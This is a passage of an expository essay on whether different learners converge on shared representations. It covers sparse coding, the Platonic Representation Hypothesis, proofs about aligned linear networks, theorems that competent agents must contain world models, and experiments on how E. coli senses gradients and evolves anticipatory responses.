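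It is less clear how much the exact penalty matters. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) compared several penalties that are stricter than the absolute value, and all produced localised, oriented templates. But according to *Sparse models for Computer Vision*, the form of the penalty strongly affects whether edges emerge and needs careful tuning. Presumably many penalties can produce such templates, but not at every setting.

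Sparse coding therefore attributes edge detectors to both a constraint from the environment and a constraint on learning. This can't be the whole explanation for artificial networks, because ordinary image classifiers develop edge detectors in their first layer without any explicit penalty on activity. Either something else in their training has a similar effect, or edge detectors are useful enough that several different pressures produce them.

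### Many tasks, large capacity and simplicity

Sparse coding covers one kind of feature in one early stage of vision. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader argument that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are approaching one shared representation. They suggest three pressures that could cause this.

The first proposed cause is the number of tasks. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. A network that only has to tell day from night could use only average brightness, but that would not be enough if it also had to name animals and judge distances. A single training objective can contain many tasks. Predicting the next word of a text, for example, can require knowledge of grammar or geography, depending on the text.

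The second pressure is capacity. If there is a best representation for some objective, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. This argument assumes that there is a single best representation, or at least that different objectives have similar ones.

But extra capacity also gives a network more ways to fit the same data, including needlessly complicated ones. Huh and colleagues therefore add a third pressure, a bias towards simple solutions. This bias comes partly from penalties that engineers add and partly from the training process itself. Huh and colleagues suggest that the bias grows stronger as networks get bigger.

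All three are learning constraints, but the first also depends on the environment, since the tasks have to be about the same world. Huh and colleagues restrict their claim accordingly. A network that only predicts protein shapes and one that only keeps a car in its lane may have very little in common, and a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that don't reflect reality.

### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

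These pressures don't specify what the shared representation would be. Huh and colleagues derive one candidate for an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. In this world, each kind of observation, such as pictures or words, gives every event a distinct label without error.

A *contrastive learner* receives pairs of observations, some taken close together in time and others drawn independently at random, and has to tell the two kinds of pair apart. It represents each observation as a vector, a list of numbers, and classifies each pair using the *dot product* of the two vectors, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The table of dot products for all pairs is called the *kernel*, and it shows which observations the learner treats as similar.

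The best possible judge would use the *pointwise mutual information* of the two observations,

PMI(a,b) = log₂ [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a,b) is the probability of finding a and b close together. PMI is positive for things that occur together more often than chance, and negative for things that avoid each other. Its average over all pairs is the ordinary mutual information.

For example, suppose that every hour is either sunny or rainy, with equal probability, and that the weather tends to persist. The probabilities for two neighbouring hours are:

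| | Second hour sunny | Second hour rainy |
|---|---|---|
| First hour sunny | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First hour rainy | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If two hours were drawn at random, each combination of sun and rain would have probability 0.25. The PMI of sun with sun is therefore log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.68 bits, and the PMI of sun with rain is log₂(0.1/0.25) = −1.32 bits.

Suppose the learner sees five neighbouring pairs for every four random ones. When it sees two sunny hours, the odds that they are neighbours are 5 × 0.4 to 4 × 0.25, or 2 to 1, which is a log odds of 1 bit. For one sunny and one rainy hour, the odds are 5 × 0.1 to 4 × 0.25, or 1 to 2, which is a log odds of −1 bit. Each log odds is the pair's PMI plus 0.32 bits, a constant that comes from the 5-to-4 mix of pairs. The learner can match the log odds for every pair by representing sun as +1 and rain as −1, because the dot product is then 1 for matching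 hours and −1 for mixed ones.

A second network that reads the words "sun" and "rain" in a weather diary has the same table of probabilities to learn. It might represent sun as −1 and rain as +1, or use longer vectors, but the two networks converge in the sense that their dot products must be the same.

The derivation needs several assumptions besides a contrastive objective. The networks must have enough data and find the best solution. The world must also change smoothly enough. If the weather usually switched between sun and rain from one hour to the next, the vector for sun would need a larger dot product with the vector for rain than with itself, and the vector for rain would need a larger one with sun than with itself. No two vectors can meet both conditions. Finally, each kind of observation must preserve everything about an event. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations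 don't. A description can't fully convey what a solar eclipse looks like, and it's hard to see how a photograph could express a belief in free speech. They suggest that representations based on different information would agree only as far as their inputs overlap.

A check on real data counted which pixel colours occur near each other in a set of small photographs, and separately measured how language models represent 20 colour words. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. This fits the theory, but the models were trained on text by people who see colours, so the result doesn't rule out a common source.

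### Co-occurrence and reality

The hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks recover the reality behind the shadows. Three later papers accept, at least for the sake of argument, that networks become more alike, but object to this interpretation.

*Reality and Practice*, from 2026, points out that the derivation ends in a co-occurrence statistic. The kernel describes how observations relate to each other in whatever process produced the data, and the mathematics does not require an ideal reality behind the observations. The paper offers an alternative based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful compressions that people maintain by using them. On this view, networks would be converging on current human practice, which could change.

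In the weather example, if people mostly take photographs and write diary entries on sunny days, the network trained on photographs and the one trained on diaries will both learn probabilities that reflect those habits as well as the weather, and they will still agree with each other. This can't happen in the idealised world, where the data are a fair sample of events, but pictures and text from the internet are not a fair sample. Agreement between networks trained on them could therefore come from the world or from the people who recorded it.

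Even with perfect data, the kernel would also describe the world incompletely, because it contains only pairwise statistics. For example, it would miss the link between two independent fair coin flips and a record of whether they match, since any two of these three variables are independent.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a more basic objection to Huh and colleagues, who describe the endpoint of convergence as a model of the probability distribution over events. A distribution is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it, and the paper finds it unclear what Huh and colleagues think they converge to instead. The kernel is a reasonable answer for contrastive learners, but it hasn't been derived for every kind of network.

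*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the hypothesis to an old puzzle in philosophy, the *disjunction problem*. Suppose an internal state becomes active when an animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a fox in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or fox in poor light" and always be right. The correlations are the same in both cases, so they can't show which description is correct. The paper suggests looking at what the system uses the state for. Both descriptions count as features in the sense used here, so the puzzle is mainly a reason to be careful when naming features.

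### What the training process adds

Huh and colleagues' derivation doesn't cover how a network finds the best solution, which matters because there is usually more than one. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) studied a case in which nearly all of the best solutions disagree, but training selects ones that agree.

They used *deep linear networks*, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. Such networks can't learn anything complicated, but researchers often use them as a mathematical model of how training proceeds. Two networks may differ in the number and size of their layers, and in the fixed parts before and after the layers that learn. They also receive the same data in different formats, each a reversible linear transformation of the other. Two layers are perfectly aligned if their kernels are the same except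 for an overall scale factor.

Most solutions are not aligned. In any network that solves the task perfectly, one layer can stretch some direction of the hidden activity tenfold while the next layer shrinks it back. The output stays the same, but this changes which inputs produce similar hidden activity. There are infinitely many such rescalings, and almost all of them destroy the alignment.

*Stochastic gradient descent*, the standard training method, estimates from a few examples at a time how to change each weight to reduce the error, and then takes a small step. The list of suggested changes is the *gradient*. Because the correct answers in the data contain some noise, individual examples keep pushing on the weights even after the network has learned as much as it can. Over many steps, this approximately amounts to minimising

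average error + η × average squared size of the gradient

where η is the step size. Among solutions with equal error, training therefore drifts towards those on which individual examples push least.

Suppose two networks, each with one hidden layer, have to pass on two equally variable and equally noisy signals. Network A receives both at the same strength, but network B's sensor magnifies the second signal nine times. Each network can do the task perfectly with infinitely many different settings of its weights. In the solutions with the smallest gradients, both hidden layers carry the two signals at equal strength, despite the different sensors. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem generalises this result. At any minimum of the combined quantity, every hidden layer of one network is perfectly aligned with every hidden layer of the other.

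The search itself is the cause, so this is a nearly pure example of a learning constraint. None of Huh and colleagues' three pressures is responsible. There is only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function.

Ziyin and Chuang also list six things that break the alignment:

- Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, preserves traces of the input format. In the example above, network B's hidden layer would carry the second signal three times as strongly as the first, while network A's would carry both equally.
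- Gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no noise, preserves certain relations among the starting weights, so networks that start differently end differently.
- Transforming the correct answers changes the hidden representation, although transforming the inputs does not.
- A network may get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one.
- Each network's data may contain information that the other's lacks.
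- The aligned solution may lie where the error changes so steeply with the weights that steps of ordinary size can't reach it.

The proof also needs the remaining errors to be independent of the input, which won't hold for most real tasks.

These conditions are restrictive. Engineers routinely use weight decay, so even a linear network trained in the usual way could miss the shared solution. The result is also less surprising for the middle layers than it sounds, because in the shared solution those layers do little more than rotate their input. And the theorem concerns the minima of a formula that approximates stochastic gradient descent, so it doesn't prove that training always reaches them. Ziyin and Chuang do report that experiments with deep linear networks in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the theorem first appeared, showed perfect alignment.

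Two perfectly aligned networks can also have different individual features. Rotating a hidden layer changes what each artificial neuron responds to but leaves every dot product the same. One network could therefore have a neuron for "dog" while the other has only neurons that respond to mixtures of features.

### What competent agents must know

Several other theorems assume that an agent succeeds, but nothing about how it learned. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) is about agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes in known ways. It gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

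The proof recovers this knowledge from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. Someone tells it that a machine will make it rain with probability q and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.375, then the normal chance of rain must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. By trying many mixtures of such interventions, Richens and Everitt can work out the probabilities and which variables cause which.

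The recovered model is exact in almost all environments if the agent always makes the best decision. If the agent falls slightly short, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. The model covers only the variables that affect how well the agent does, so agents with different goals may need to know about different parts of the world. The agent must also cope with changes to all those variables, which is a demanding condition for any real animal or machine. The proof also assumes the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction could be removed.

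In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that act on their environment and can pursue many goals. They assumed that the environment has a limited number of states, that the agent can always see which one it is in, and that each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A *world model* here is an estimate of those probabilities.

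Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. An agent can achieve its goal in two ways. It can press a left button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pulls, or press a right button and then have it open more than k times. A competent agent presses whichever button gives it the better chance. If it switches from right to left as k rises past about 30, the door must open about 30% of the time, and an observer can learn this without looking inside the agent.

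If an agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimated probability for a door that opens half the time is off by at most 0.075. For a door that opens 1% of the time, the limit is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events. The limit shrinks as the goals get longer. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell at the predicted rate as the goals got longer.

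Agents whose goals depend only on the result of their next action are an exception. They need to know only which action is best, so they don't need a world model, and no procedure can recover one from their behaviour.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. In the random case, δ must be below one half.

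An agent that can't see everything also needs memory. Two bakers may look at the same closed oven, but one put the bread in a minute ago and the other an hour ago. To bet well on whether the bread is done, they need different memory states. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves more generally that, to do well on average, an agent must have different memory states for histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

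Nayebi also proved that two agents' memories match up to relabelling if both agents face the same tests, both do almost perfectly, and neither remembers anything that the tests don't require. The last condition is demanding, because a baker who also remembers the colour of the customer's hat bets just as well but has a different memory. The result therefore depends on pressure to forget as well as to succeed, much as sparse coding needs both of its terms.

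In the theory of natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell had to assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. These theorems help to justify that assumption. If Alice and Bob are both competent at long enough goals in the same environment, their behaviour must contain nearly the same predictions. But nearly the same may not be enough, as the example of the million-bit message showed.

The theorem also leaves open what form the world model takes. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without having any internal state for "door" or "probability of opening". The researchers also choose the list of states in advance, so the theorem can't show that the agent divides the world into those same states. Agents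 that meet the theorem's conditions must share knowledge of the world, but they may represent it with different features.

### Convergence that depends on shared pressures

The *convergent abstraction hypothesis* starts from these dependencies on the learner. The forum post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares abstractions to body shapes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but ended up with similar bodies, because all of them had to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different. The post argues that learners with similar data and similar pressures will likewise form similar abstractions, but that these may diverge when the pressures or the architecture change.

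According to the post, some abstractions should be very widespread, because computation always uses resources and compression saves them. An exact description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but its position, speed and a few other quantities are enough for most purposes. Aliens would therefore probably have concepts of solid objects, arithmetic and geometry, but they would share our notions of chairs, money and promises only if they studied us.

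Image classifiers can give the same answers as people without learning the same abstractions. They mostly agree with people about which ordinary photographs show an apple, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make a classifier confidently label an apple as a toaster when people still see an apple. Training classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions brings them much closer to human judgement. Classifiers trained with and without this requirement can learn from the same pictures, so the difference between them is good evidence that human-like abstractions depend partly on the learner.

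The post's author is particularly interested in moral concepts. If an AI system's concept of "good" matches ours only under the conditions of its training, the match could fail when people rely on it heavily or train the system further.

One respondent questioned whether the new hypothesis differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis. They argued that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and memory, and that nearly every learner faces them. Abstractions that follow from these pressures alone would be both convergent and natural. The respondent added that a version of the hypothesis that required agents to share more than these pressures would no longer be interesting. They also guessed that very different agents would not arrive at "good" as an abstraction.

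Another commenter thought the answer depends on the environment. Systems that learn chess have little choice in how to describe the board, so their descriptions should largely agree. In a strategy game where players can combine parts of the game world in many ways, what a system learns first may affect everything it learns later.

Prediction and economy seem close to universal, but they can take different forms. Sparse coding penalises activity, weight decay penalises large weights, and the noise in gradient descent penalises large gradients. In the example of the two signals, weight decay and gradient noise lead network B to different hidden layers, although both could be described as a preference for simple solutions. A shared pressure to be economical is therefore not enough to determine the representation.

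Whether this counts as a failure to converge depends on which differences matter, which the commenters also disagreed about. One argued that concepts are clusters, and that clusters depend on the coordinates. For example, colours that are close together in red, green and blue coordinates may be far apart in hue, saturation and lightness. Another replied that natural abstractions don't need clusters, since information theory gives the same answer in any coordinates that preserve the information. Network B's two possible hidden layers are equivalent by that standard, because each is a reversible stretching of the other, but they differ when compared by dot products, as Huh and colleagues and Ziyin and Chuang do.

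## Experiments on what bacteria track and predict

The theorems about natural latents and world models concern idealised agents, whereas *E. coli* is a real agent simple enough for researchers to measure the chemistry linking what it senses to how it moves. It also divides so quickly that they can change its environment and see whether new responses evolve within a few months.

### How a cell climbs a gradient

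*E. coli* can't steer. It swims roughly straight for about a second, in what biologists call a *run*, and then *tumbles*, which leaves it pointing in a more or less random direction. It moves towards an attractant by delaying its tumbles while the concentration is rising. This behaviour is *chemotaxis*. The cell relies on comparisons over time because, according to Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, random jostling turns it before it could reliably compare the concentrations at its two ends. The mechanism has three steps:

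1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors in the cell's membrane. Within about a twentieth of a second, the receptors reduce the activity of an attached enzyme, CheA.
2. Active CheA modifies a small protein, CheY, which makes the motors tumble. When CheA is less active, the cell tumbles less often and its runs get longer.
3. Other enzymes slowly attach methyl groups to the inactive receptors. This *methylation* turns CheA back on, so most of the response disappears after about ten seconds, even if the attractant is still there.

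The methylation level therefore works as a memory of the concentration a few seconds ago. In a standard model, which Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020) use in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, the fraction of receptors that are active is

a = 1/(1 + e^f), with f = N(ln c − αm)

Here c is the concentration, m is the methylation level, N is the number of receptors that switch together, and α sets how strongly methylation acts. The equation subtracts methylation from the logarithm of the concentration, so the activity depends on the ratio of the present concentration to the past concentration that methylation records.

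Suppose N is 6, and methylation has settled at a level that keeps half the receptors active. Just after a sudden change, before methylation can catch up, the model gives these results:

| Concentration changes from | Ratio | Active receptors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 2 to 3 | 1.5 | 8.1% |
| 100 to 110 | 1.1 | 36% |

Raising the attractant concentration from 1 to 2 has the same effect as raising it from 2 to 4, as long as the cell has had time to adapt to 2. A step from 2 to 3 adds as much attractant as a step from 1 to 2, but has a smaller effect. Biologists call this property *fold-change detection*. In its strict form, the whole response must be the same for equal ratios, including how long the cell takes to recover.

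In a real gradient the changes are much smaller. If the concentration rises by about 10% per millimetre, a cell swimming straight up the gradient at 23 micrometres per second meets a rise of only 0.2% per second. The relevant signal is how fast the logarithm of the concentration changes over time, which equals its change per unit of distance along the gradient multiplied by the cell's speed in that direction.

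### Weber's law in bacteria and people

Human senses have a similar property. Under *Weber's law*, the smallest difference a person can notice is proportional to the starting level. For example, someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 grams can just tell 1,000 grams from about 1,020 grams.

Weber's law is the special case of fold-change detection for small changes. In *Predicting Chemical Environments of Bacteria from Receptor Signaling*, Clausznitzer, Micali and colleagues (2014) tested it in *E. coli* by adding and removing an attractant at several background concentrations. To shift the signalling activity by 8% of its usual level, they had to change the concentration by about 5.4% of the background, and for a 16% shift, by about 11.5%. For both response sizes, the required change was proportional to the background concentration.

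Fold-change detection held less well for large changes. Cells exposed to the same large fold change at different background concentrations took different times to recover. In the model, fold-change detection holds only in two concentration ranges, one for each of the cell's two main receptor types. Within these ranges, there is enough attractant to bind to inactive receptors but too little to saturate active ones. At lower concentrations, the response depends on the absolute change in concentration.

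Ratios are useful to track because they stay the same when a source gets stronger or weaker. If a source of sugar releases twice as much, the concentration doubles everywhere around it, but the percentage rise per millimetre doesn't change. A cell that responds to ratios can therefore move towards weak and strong sources in the same way. Likewise, if the light on a scene doubles, every surface becomes twice as bright, but the ratios of brightness between surfaces stay the same.

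Adler, Mayo and Alon (2014), in *Logarithmic and Power Law Input-Output Relations in Sensory Systems with Fold-Change Detection*, analysed two kinds of circuit that can detect ratios. In a *feed-forward* circuit, the input increases both the output and a second substance that suppresses the output. If the suppression is strong enough, doubling the second substance halves the output. A step in the input from 1 to 2 then doubles the output until the second substance also doubles and brings the output back down. A step from 2 to 4 has the same effect. In a *feedback* circuit, the output itself drives the substance that suppresses it. Models of *E. coli* chemotaxis use feedback, with methylation as the memory.

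The two circuits differ in how the peak response grows with the size of the step. In the feed-forward circuit, it grows approximately logarithmically if the suppression is gradual, and as a power law if the suppression is steep. In the feedback circuit that Adler and colleagues studied, it grows only as a power law. They reanalysed measurements of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* and found that the feed-forward circuit with gradual suppression fitted best. *E. coli* and *Dictyostelium* therefore seem to have reached the same feature by different mechanisms, which counts against the idea that they inherited a ratio-detecting circuit from a common ancestor. They may still both need one because they follow chemical signals.

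Responses in both bacteria and people depend on ratios, but the comparison is loose because human senses don't all have the same response curve. Perceived intensity sometimes grows as a logarithm of the stimulus and sometimes as a power of it, with different powers for brightness, length and electric shock.

Clausznitzer and colleagues also inferred *E. coli*'s usual environment from its receptors. They assumed, as in efficient coding, that evolution has matched the receptors to that environment, and calculated which concentrations would let the receptors transmit the most information. They predicted that *E. coli* mostly encounters exponential gradients, in which the concentration rises by the same percentage over each millimetre. Because they assumed that the receptors fit the environment, their result isn't evidence of that fit. Testing it would require independent measurements of gradients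 in the gut, which are hard to make.

### The receptors as an optimal filter

A *filter* is a rule for estimating something hidden from a stream of noisy measurements. It is *optimal* if its estimate is the one Bayes' rule gives from all the measurements so far. For a cell in a gradient, the hidden fact is whether it is swimming up or down it.

Nakamura and Kobayashi derived the optimal filter for a simplified cell that moves along a line, turns around at random, and senses the logarithm of the concentration with some noise. If Z is the probability that the cell is swimming down the gradient, the filter updates it by the rule

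dZ/dt = −R(Z − p) + K·Z(1 − Z)·dY/dt

The second term accounts for new evidence. Y is the noisy measurement with its sign reversed, so a falling concentration increases Z. K is larger when the gradient is steep or the noise is low, because the evidence is then more reliable. The first term accounts for turns. A cell that was probably swimming up a moment ago may have turned since, so without new evidence Z drifts back to p, the usual probability of swimming down. R is the rate of this drift and should match how often the cell turns.

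Without the noise, and written in terms of odds, this rule has the same form as the receptor model. The probability of swimming down replaces receptor activity, the drift back to p replaces methylation, and K replaces N. With K = 6, a sudden 10% rise in concentration lowers the probability of swimming down from 50% to 36%, the same drop as for receptor activity in the table above. This partly answers Wentworth's complaint that the equations for *E. coli* contain nothing that looks like a belief, since one can rewrite these particular equations as a belief that changes with evidence.

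The theory also predicts how fast methylation should change at each level of receptor activity. Nakamura and Kobayashi compared this prediction with a curve that other researchers had inferred from experiments. They got a close match by adjusting two constants, and the fitted curve reproduced both the gentle slope at medium activity and the sharp drop near full activity. The fitted value of p was 0.28, as if the cell expected to be swimming down 28% of the time.

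The fitted value of R was much less convincing. It was about 0.034 per second, which would give the filter a memory of around 30 seconds. Measurements of tumbling suggest that the best value is between 0.3 and 1 per second, or a memory of 1 to 3 seconds. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that cells may tumble less often in their natural surroundings, or that N may really be 15 to 20. But even with N = 20, R would be only 0.11 per second. Evolution may also have produced the right form of network without the best settings. The match is therefore good evidence that the network suits the problem of estimating direction from noisy measurements, but not that *E. coli* solves it optimally.

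### How much information a cell gets

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information real cells acquire about the changing concentration. They fixed cells in place and attached fluorescent labels to CheY and to the protein that deactivates it. The light from the labels revealed how active CheA was in each cell. They then made three kinds of measurement:

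- To find the response to a signal, they raised and lowered the attractant concentration around 442 cells by 10%, ten times in each direction.
- To find the internal noise, they recorded 262 cells at a constant concentration.
- To find what signals a cell normally meets, they tracked other cells as they swam freely.

The resulting information rate was 0.22g² bits per second, where g is the change in the natural log of concentration per millimetre. When g = 0.2, the concentration rises by about 22% per millimetre and a cell gets about 0.009 bits per second. This is similar to the information in a single report of a fair coin flip that has about a 56% chance of being correct. At that rate, a cell takes almost two minutes to acquire one bit. It would need about 1 bit per second to know for certain, before each decision to tumble, whether the concentration was rising.

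The cells nevertheless use this information well. Mattingly and colleagues calculated the maximum speed at which a cell with *E. coli*'s typical pattern of runs and tumbles could climb a gradient with a given information rate, then measured how fast cells climbed real gradients. At g = 0.2, cells climbed at an average of about 0.9 micrometres per second, which is 3.8% of their swimming speed and 66% of the calculated maximum. Cells can climb with so little information because the small biases in their decisions add up over many runs.

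The calculation also shows that in a shallow gradient, the best response for a run-and-tumble swimmer depends only on how fast the logarithm of the concentration is changing now. The environment, the goal of climbing the gradient and the way the cell moves all favour this feature. Larger cells such as *Dictyostelium* compare the concentration at the two ends of their bodies and choose a direction to move in, so they can use a different feature of the same gradient.

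### Noise inside and outside the cell

For nearly fifty years, most biologists thought physics set the limit on the accuracy of chemotaxis. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell pointed out that attractant molecules arrive at a cell at random, so even a perfect detector would make errors. At a concentration of 1 micromolar, about 120,000 molecules of the attractant aspartate reach the receptors each second. If g = 0.1, a cell swimming straight up the gradient would meet about 270 more molecules in one second than in the second before. But the difference between the two counts varies randomly by about 490, so a single comparison would often be wrong.

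Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that real cells are far from this limit, which implies that most of the noise comes from inside the cell. They repeated their measurements at three background concentrations and compared the information in CheA activity with the information in the arriving molecules. In very shallow gradients, CheA activity contained at most about 1.4% as much. This rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered, mainly because even a poor detector does fairly well when the signal is strong. They estimated that the best 5% of cells might get about five times closer to the limit than a typical cell, but would still be far from it.

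According to Mattingly and colleagues, Berg and Purcell reached the wrong conclusion because they assumed that a cell must judge the gradient accurately on every run. In simulations, cells climbed gradients even when the signal was far too weak for that.

It isn't yet clear what prevents *E. coli* from sensing more accurately. The receptors must work over a wide range of concentrations, which reduces their sensitivity at high ones. They also sit in dense clusters that amplify signals but probably add noise. Different receptor types share these clusters, which weakens the response to any one chemical. More accurate sensing might also use more energy than the benefit justifies, or make the cell worse at other tasks, such as staying near a concentration peak after reaching it. Mattingly and colleagues suggest looking for individual cells that approach the physical limit. If there are any, the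 cell's machinery is capable of more accurate sensing, and the usual inaccuracy must come from energy demands or trade-offs with other tasks.

In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, Endres (2026) argues that using so little of the available information doesn't make *E. coli* bad at chemotaxis. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, but in shallow gradients these errors cancel out in the cell's average climbing speed. *Dictyostelium* lacks this protection because an error in its estimate sends it in the wrong direction. Endres's argument is consistent with the finding that less noisy cells could climb faster, because his calculation keeps the strength of the response fixed, whereas a cell with less noise could respond more strongly to the same signal.

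This means that a feature and its precision may have different explanations. The environment and the task explain why a run-and-tumble swimmer should track changes in the logarithm of concentration, while constraints inside the cell explain why it tracks them so roughly. Two agents could therefore share a feature but differ a hundredfold in how much information they have about it.

### The loop between sensing and movement

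A swimming cell also creates its own signals, because in a steady gradient the concentration around it changes only when it moves. In 2026, two groups studied how information flows in both directions.

In *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation*, Chen, Leighton and colleagues (2026) measured the flow of information from the signal to the cell's next action and from the action to the next signal. They used *transfer entropy*, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another's next state, beyond what the second variable's own past does. They simplified it by using only the present state instead of the whole past.

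Their simplest model shows why both matter. A cell is either running or tumbling, and heading either up or down the gradient. Suppose it is five times more likely than usual to start tumbling when heading down, and five times less likely when heading up. If it changes heading ten times more slowly during runs than during tumbles, it might spend 51 percentage points more of its time running up than running down. If it changed heading as fast during runs as during tumbles, its actions wouldn't help predict the next signal, and the difference would fall to 17 points. The cell would react just as well, but a good heading wouldn't last long enough to be very useful.

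In this model, a formula that combines the two flows explained about 95% of the variation in performance, while the flow from signal to action alone explained about 40%. Chen and colleagues then applied the formula to recordings of more than 5,000 hours of swimming *E. coli*, 600 hours of crawling worms and 13 hours of walking flies, and to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The formula roughly predicted how well each group navigated. Some groups of bacteria climbed at nearly the same speed with different balances between the two flows, so groups that perform equally well may use different strategies.

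*Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation* (Das and ten Wolde, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and simulations. In shallow gradients, Das and ten Wolde could predict the speed of a simulated *E. coli* from the two flows and the relative speed of sensing and movement, without fitting any constants. They also found that too strong a response is harmful, because the cell starts reacting to its own sensory noise. But they disagree with Chen and colleagues' simplification, because in one of their models the two flows determined performance only when the calculation included the whole past. This objection is especially relevant to a cell with a memory of about ten seconds.

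These results show that a few quantities can describe navigation in very different agents, but they are weaker evidence that the agents share features. Chen and colleagues chose the signal for each agent and reduced it to two values, such as up and down or odour and no odour. Their method assumes these are the signals that matter, so it can't show whether a worm and a bacterium came to track the same thing.

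### Bacteria that anticipate

Some bacterial responses prepare the cell for a change that hasn't happened yet. In 2008 Tagkopoulos and colleagues reported that *E. coli* responds to a rise in temperature partly as if oxygen were running out. When the bacterium enters a mammal's gut, the temperature rises before oxygen falls, as Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*. In 2009 Mitchell and colleagues found that the sugar lactose switches on genes for digesting maltose, but maltose doesn't switch on the lactose genes. *E. coli* usually meets maltose further along the gut than lactose.

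Both links could come from the natural order of events or from an accident of the cell's chemistry, so both groups changed the pattern of events in the laboratory. The bacteria's linked response to heat and low oxygen soon weakened when the two no longer occurred together, and *E. coli* that repeatedly encountered lactose without maltose lost its early response to maltose.

Mahilkar and colleagues did the reverse and created a link that the ancestor didn't have. They alternated the sugar rhamnose with paraquat, a poison that causes oxidative stress. The two had no known connection in the cell's gene regulation. Every 12 hours they moved one hundredth of each culture into the other condition, which allowed six or seven generations of growth. The experiment lasted about 850 generations, or roughly two months. Three populations evolved in this alternating environment, three with rhamnose only,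 and three with paraquat only.

To test for anticipation, they grew each population with or without rhamnose, moved it to paraquat, and measured its growth. This table shows how many populations grew faster in paraquat after rhamnose:

| Environment during evolution | 300 generations | 600 generations | 850 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhamnose and paraquat in turn | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
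| Rhamnose only | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Paraquat only | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The size of the advantage varied between populations, and some of the growth differences had weak statistical support, with a threshold as loose as p < 0.15. The evidence from gene expression was more convincing. Rhamnose alone partly switched on *soxS*, a gene that controls the defence against oxidative stress, in all three alternating populations but not in the ancestor or any of the six control populations.

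All three populations had a mutation in the same gene for using glycerol, which was in their growth medium. Their other mutations differed. One population had a mutation in a gene that regulates stress responses, another in ribosomal RNA, and the third in genes that included a potassium transporter. None had a mutation in the known regulators of rhamnose use or of *soxS*. Mahilkar and colleagues couldn't explain exactly how the new link works, but the populations seem to have evolved it through different mutations.

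Of the evidence so far, these experiments come closest to the ideal test of changing the environment while keeping the learner the same. The ancestor had no link between rhamnose and oxidative stress, so the populations can't have inherited one. The controls show that the two conditions produced the link only when they alternated, not when either was used alone. But all the populations started from the same strain, so the experiments can't show whether a very different learner would have found the same regularity.

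### When anticipation isn't worth the cost

Bacteria in a regular environment don't always anticipate what comes next. In *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) used published data on where seven nutrients are most abundant along the gut to predict which nutrients should switch on or off the genes for using others. They then measured gene activity in *E. coli* grown on each nutrient. Their predictions of anticipation were right 67% of the time, which is modest support, since guessing between "on" and "off" would be right about half the time. For pairs of nutrients with similar distributions, where a cell would need both sets of genes at once, 15 of 18 predictions were correct.

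The pair galactose and maltose was one of the failures. Galactose is most abundant near the start of the gut and maltose near the end, but galactose switches the maltose genes off. Rai and colleagues used a chemical to cause random mutations, then screened 455 colonies for cells in which galactose switches those genes on. They found several, and traced the change in three of them to mutations in one gene or in the control region of another. Repairing these mutations restored the original response. Evolution could therefore easily produce the link.

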